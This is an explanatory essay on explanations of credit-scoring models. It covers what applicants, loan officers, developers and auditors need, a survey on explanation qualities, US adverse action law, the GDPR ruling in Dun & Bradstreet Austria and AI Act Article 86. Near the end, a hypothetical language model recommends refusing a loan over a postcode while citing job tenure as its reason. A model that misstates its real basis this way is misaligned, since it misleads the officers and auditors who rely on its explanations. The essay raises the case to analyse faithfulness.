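
### Four people who use one model

The refused applicant has to decide whether to apply again, what to change first and whether to dispute the refusal. A false reason could delay her by a year. A missing reason can do as much harm. If the bank has recorded someone else's debt under her name, she may not find out unless the letter mentions debt. She needs a few reasons, in ordinary words, that are correct for her case. She doesn't need to know how the model treats everyone else.

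The loan officer decides whether to follow the model's score on each application. Suppose a file includes a letter from another lender, admitting that it reported the applicant's missed payments by mistake. If the explanation of her score cites missed payments and high debt, he knows that the score of 70 is too high. It wouldn't matter much if the explanation exaggerated the points for missed payments, as long as it named them. The errors that harm him are the ones that make a wrong score look right. He has many files to review, so he also needs an explanation he can read in a minute.

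The developer decides what to change in the model. If it refuses too many good customers and an explanation attributes this to the record of missed payments, she will work on that input. But if the model relies instead on late fees, which nearly always accompany missed payments, her work won't fix the problem. She needs an explanation that is accurate about the model's process as well as its behaviour. She can spend days studying it and put up with technical detail.

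The auditor decides whether the bank treats applicants lawfully. She can learn little from one accurate letter, because the bank could have chosen a comparison that hides the effect of an applicant's address. Omissions are the main danger for her, so she needs an explanation that is accurate for all kinds of applicants, even if it is long.

### What experts and users say they need

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, about which qualities of an explanation matter for which uses. Each expert imagined one of five systems, such as a tool for assessing loan applications or diagnosing patients, and rated 12 qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for up to six uses. Three of the uses roughly match those of the developer, the loan officer and the auditor.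 The table gives the experts' average ratings for seven of the qualities.

| Quality of the explanation | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Showing how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Covering everything the AI uses | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
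| Consistency across similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Answering follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |

Another 32 people, who owned financial assets and knew little about explainable AI, rated the same 12 qualities for an investment tool. Both groups ranked faithfulness first overall and ranked consistency with what the reader already knows, which is close to plausibility, tenth.

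Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for some purposes. Their main example is finding out what an AI system can do, where the two groups together rated ease of understanding at 4.24 and faithfulness at 4.10. This is weak evidence of a willingness to trade, because participants rated each quality separately rather than choosing between them. Across all six uses, the experts' ratings of faithfulness ranged only from 4.09 to 4.61, while their ratings of completeness ranged from 3.11 to 4.37. The experts seem to have thought that how complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, but that it needs to be faithful for nearly every purpose.

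These are opinions about imagined tasks, and researchers may be wrong about what helps a loan officer. The survey also left out people who want to contest a decision. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a later paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), lists what various audiences need: developers need methods for changing a model's behaviour, professionals such as doctors need explanations in terms of familiar features, end users need a short rationale in human terms, and auditors need summaries of the whole system. The list also omits people like the refused applicant, who never used the system but has to live with its decision, though the law offers her more.

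### Principal reasons in US lending law

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". The duty goes back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB's Regulation B implements it. To examine what this duty implies for faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues quote the official commentary on Regulation B, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

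The notice has two purposes. Legislators thought that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. This works only if the explanation is accurate, since a lender could otherwise refuse someone because of her race and cite her debt. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and they have to understand it before they can use it to improve their applications or correct errors.

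The CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms, but it withdrew the circular in 2025. In 2026 it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it to. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither change affects the duty to send notices, the commentary on accuracy or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

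The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. They group related inputs into factors, such as credit history, that the bank can name in its notice to the applicant. They then compare the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

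Shanklin and colleagues find good legal grounds for using a reference profile close to the approval cutoff. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant, so she needs to know how far she fell short of approval, rather than of a perfect profile. One of the two example methods in the commentary also compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the example given with it uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

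The choice of reference can change the stated reason. Compared with an applicant who has no missed payments or high debt, the first bank's applicant gets 40 points for missed payments and 20 for high debt, so a letter giving only one reason would cite missed payments. But the approved applicants closest to the limit have missed payments too, and they score 40 because their debt is low. Her score is 30 points higher than theirs, entirely because of her debt, so with one of them as the reference, the letter would cite debt.

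The letter about debt gives her better advice, but it may not satisfy the commentary. Her missed payments were surely a principal reason too, because the bank would have approved her without them. A lender could avoid this problem by comparing her with more than one approved profile. An applicant with high debt but no missed payments also gets the loan, and if the lender compared her with him, it would attribute the whole difference to her missed payments.

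The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise the score by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5, whatever else is on the record. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would cite the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

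Ranking factors instead by how much the score would fall if each changed alone can miss joint effects. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. A lender that divides them evenly has to justify this by the purpose of the notice, not only by the mathematical properties of Shapley values.

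### A formula is not enough in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score indicated very good credit standing. The explanation was clear enough to read but didn't match the decision.

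An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the woman who had been scored to have the data about her, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the explanation against them.

The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because a person can't readily understand either. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. A bank that sent an applicant a complete and accurate printout of its model would therefore fail to comply.

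The judgment thus requires explanations to be both accurate and intelligible. Because an explanation must describe what was "actually applied", a plausible account of some other calculation isn't enough. The Court held that the agency must explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why its result differed from the score it had sent. Explanations must be intelligible partly because the GDPR has a general rule on how companies must communicate with people, and partly because people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons.

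The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and one counterfactual may not show this. If the first bank told its applicant only that lower debt would have got her the loan, she wouldn't learn that it had used her payment record. The bank would have to add that a clean payment record would also have got her the loan.

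The customer still can't easily check whether such an explanation is accurate. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list, but it ruled that a company withholding information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority that has the formula can test a short explanation against it. This arrangement suits the different needs of the applicant and the auditor, but it works only if someone does the test.

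### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected thinks they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant whose file a loan officer had also read. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

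Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear", meaning that people can understand them. It doesn't mention accuracy, but a letter that invents a reason doesn't explain the main elements of the decision. The GDPR's phrase about meaningful information doesn't mention accuracy either, but the Court of Justice read it as a right to learn what the company had actually done. Courts may well interpret Article 86 the same way.

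It is harder to tell when applicants can rely on this right. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were behind schedule. Under the amended timetable, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. These include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. National Law Review reports that, for the group that includes credit assessment, the classification rules apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, although Article 86 is formally in force, a lender could argue that its scoring model doesn't yet count as high-risk and that the applicant therefore has no right to an explanation under it.

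### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

If people need explanations to make decisions, perhaps researchers should judge explanations by those decisions. Orgad and colleagues call this standard actionability. They count research on explaining models as actionable if it leads people to make decisions that they would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose outside the research, such as making a model safer or knowing when to overrule it. The research is more actionable when researchers specify the action precisely, and even more so when they have tested whether the action works.

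Orgad and colleagues set a demanding standard for developers' tools. They want researchers to compare a method for changing a model's behaviour with rival explanation methods and with simpler alternatives, such as rewording the model's instructions or training it further. They cite a benchmark in which the simpler alternatives often worked better. For explanations meant for users, they want experiments on whether these help people perform their tasks better. They treat ease of understanding as independent of faithfulness. They don't ask every study to be useful immediately, and accept that exploratory work may lead to applications later.

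True explanations can be ranked by how actionable they are. Both of the second bank's letters are accurate, but the one about debt is more actionable because only it tells the applicant how to get the loan.

*From Plausible to Actionable* applies the standard to language models' explanations of their own answers. It argues that actionability adds to faithfulness but can't replace it, because an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". A false explanation can still lead to a good decision by luck. For example, an applicant who believes that the bank refused her a loan because she was new to her job, when the real reason was her debt, might stay in the job for a year, use the steady pay to clear the debt, and then get the loan.

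Acting on an unfaithful explanation can succeed without luck. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose debt payments take up more than 40% of their income, but its letters give the limit as 35%. The letters are false, but every refused applicant who gets her payments down to 35% will get the loan if nothing else about her has changed. The claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is therefore too strong if taken literally.

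But the letters are safe only because the lender knows the real limit and has set the false one below it. If it had erred by as much in the other direction and written 45%, an applicant could follow the advice exactly and be refused again. She can't tell from the letter which kind of error it contains. Even the safe error causes problems, because applicants pay off more debt than they need to, and someone at 38% who hears of the limit may not apply at all. An auditor who believed the letters would see approvals at 38% and suspect the lender of making exceptions for favoured customers. The claim should therefore be qualified to say that people can safely rely on a false account of a model only if someone who knows how it is wrong has made sure that the error won't harm the decision in question.

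*From Plausible to Actionable* describes another use that seems to conflict with its own claim. According to the paper, language models' explanations can be "questionably faithful" and still very useful if people treat them as arguments to weigh. For example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but gives as its reason that she has been in her job for only four months. The loan officer phones her employer, learns that she has worked there for four years, and approves the loan. The explanation misstated the model's reason but led to a good decision. The officer could use it safely because he checked its claim about the applicant and didn't rely on it to describe the model. An explanation used this way only has to raise points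 worth checking, even if they aren't the model's reasons.

The officer may now think that the model made a reasonable recommendation from a wrong record. If he corrects only the record, the model will keep recommending refusals for people from the same district. If an experiment measured only his decisions, the explanation would count as a success. But the developer and the auditor need to know that the model relies on the postcode, and the explanation leaves that out.
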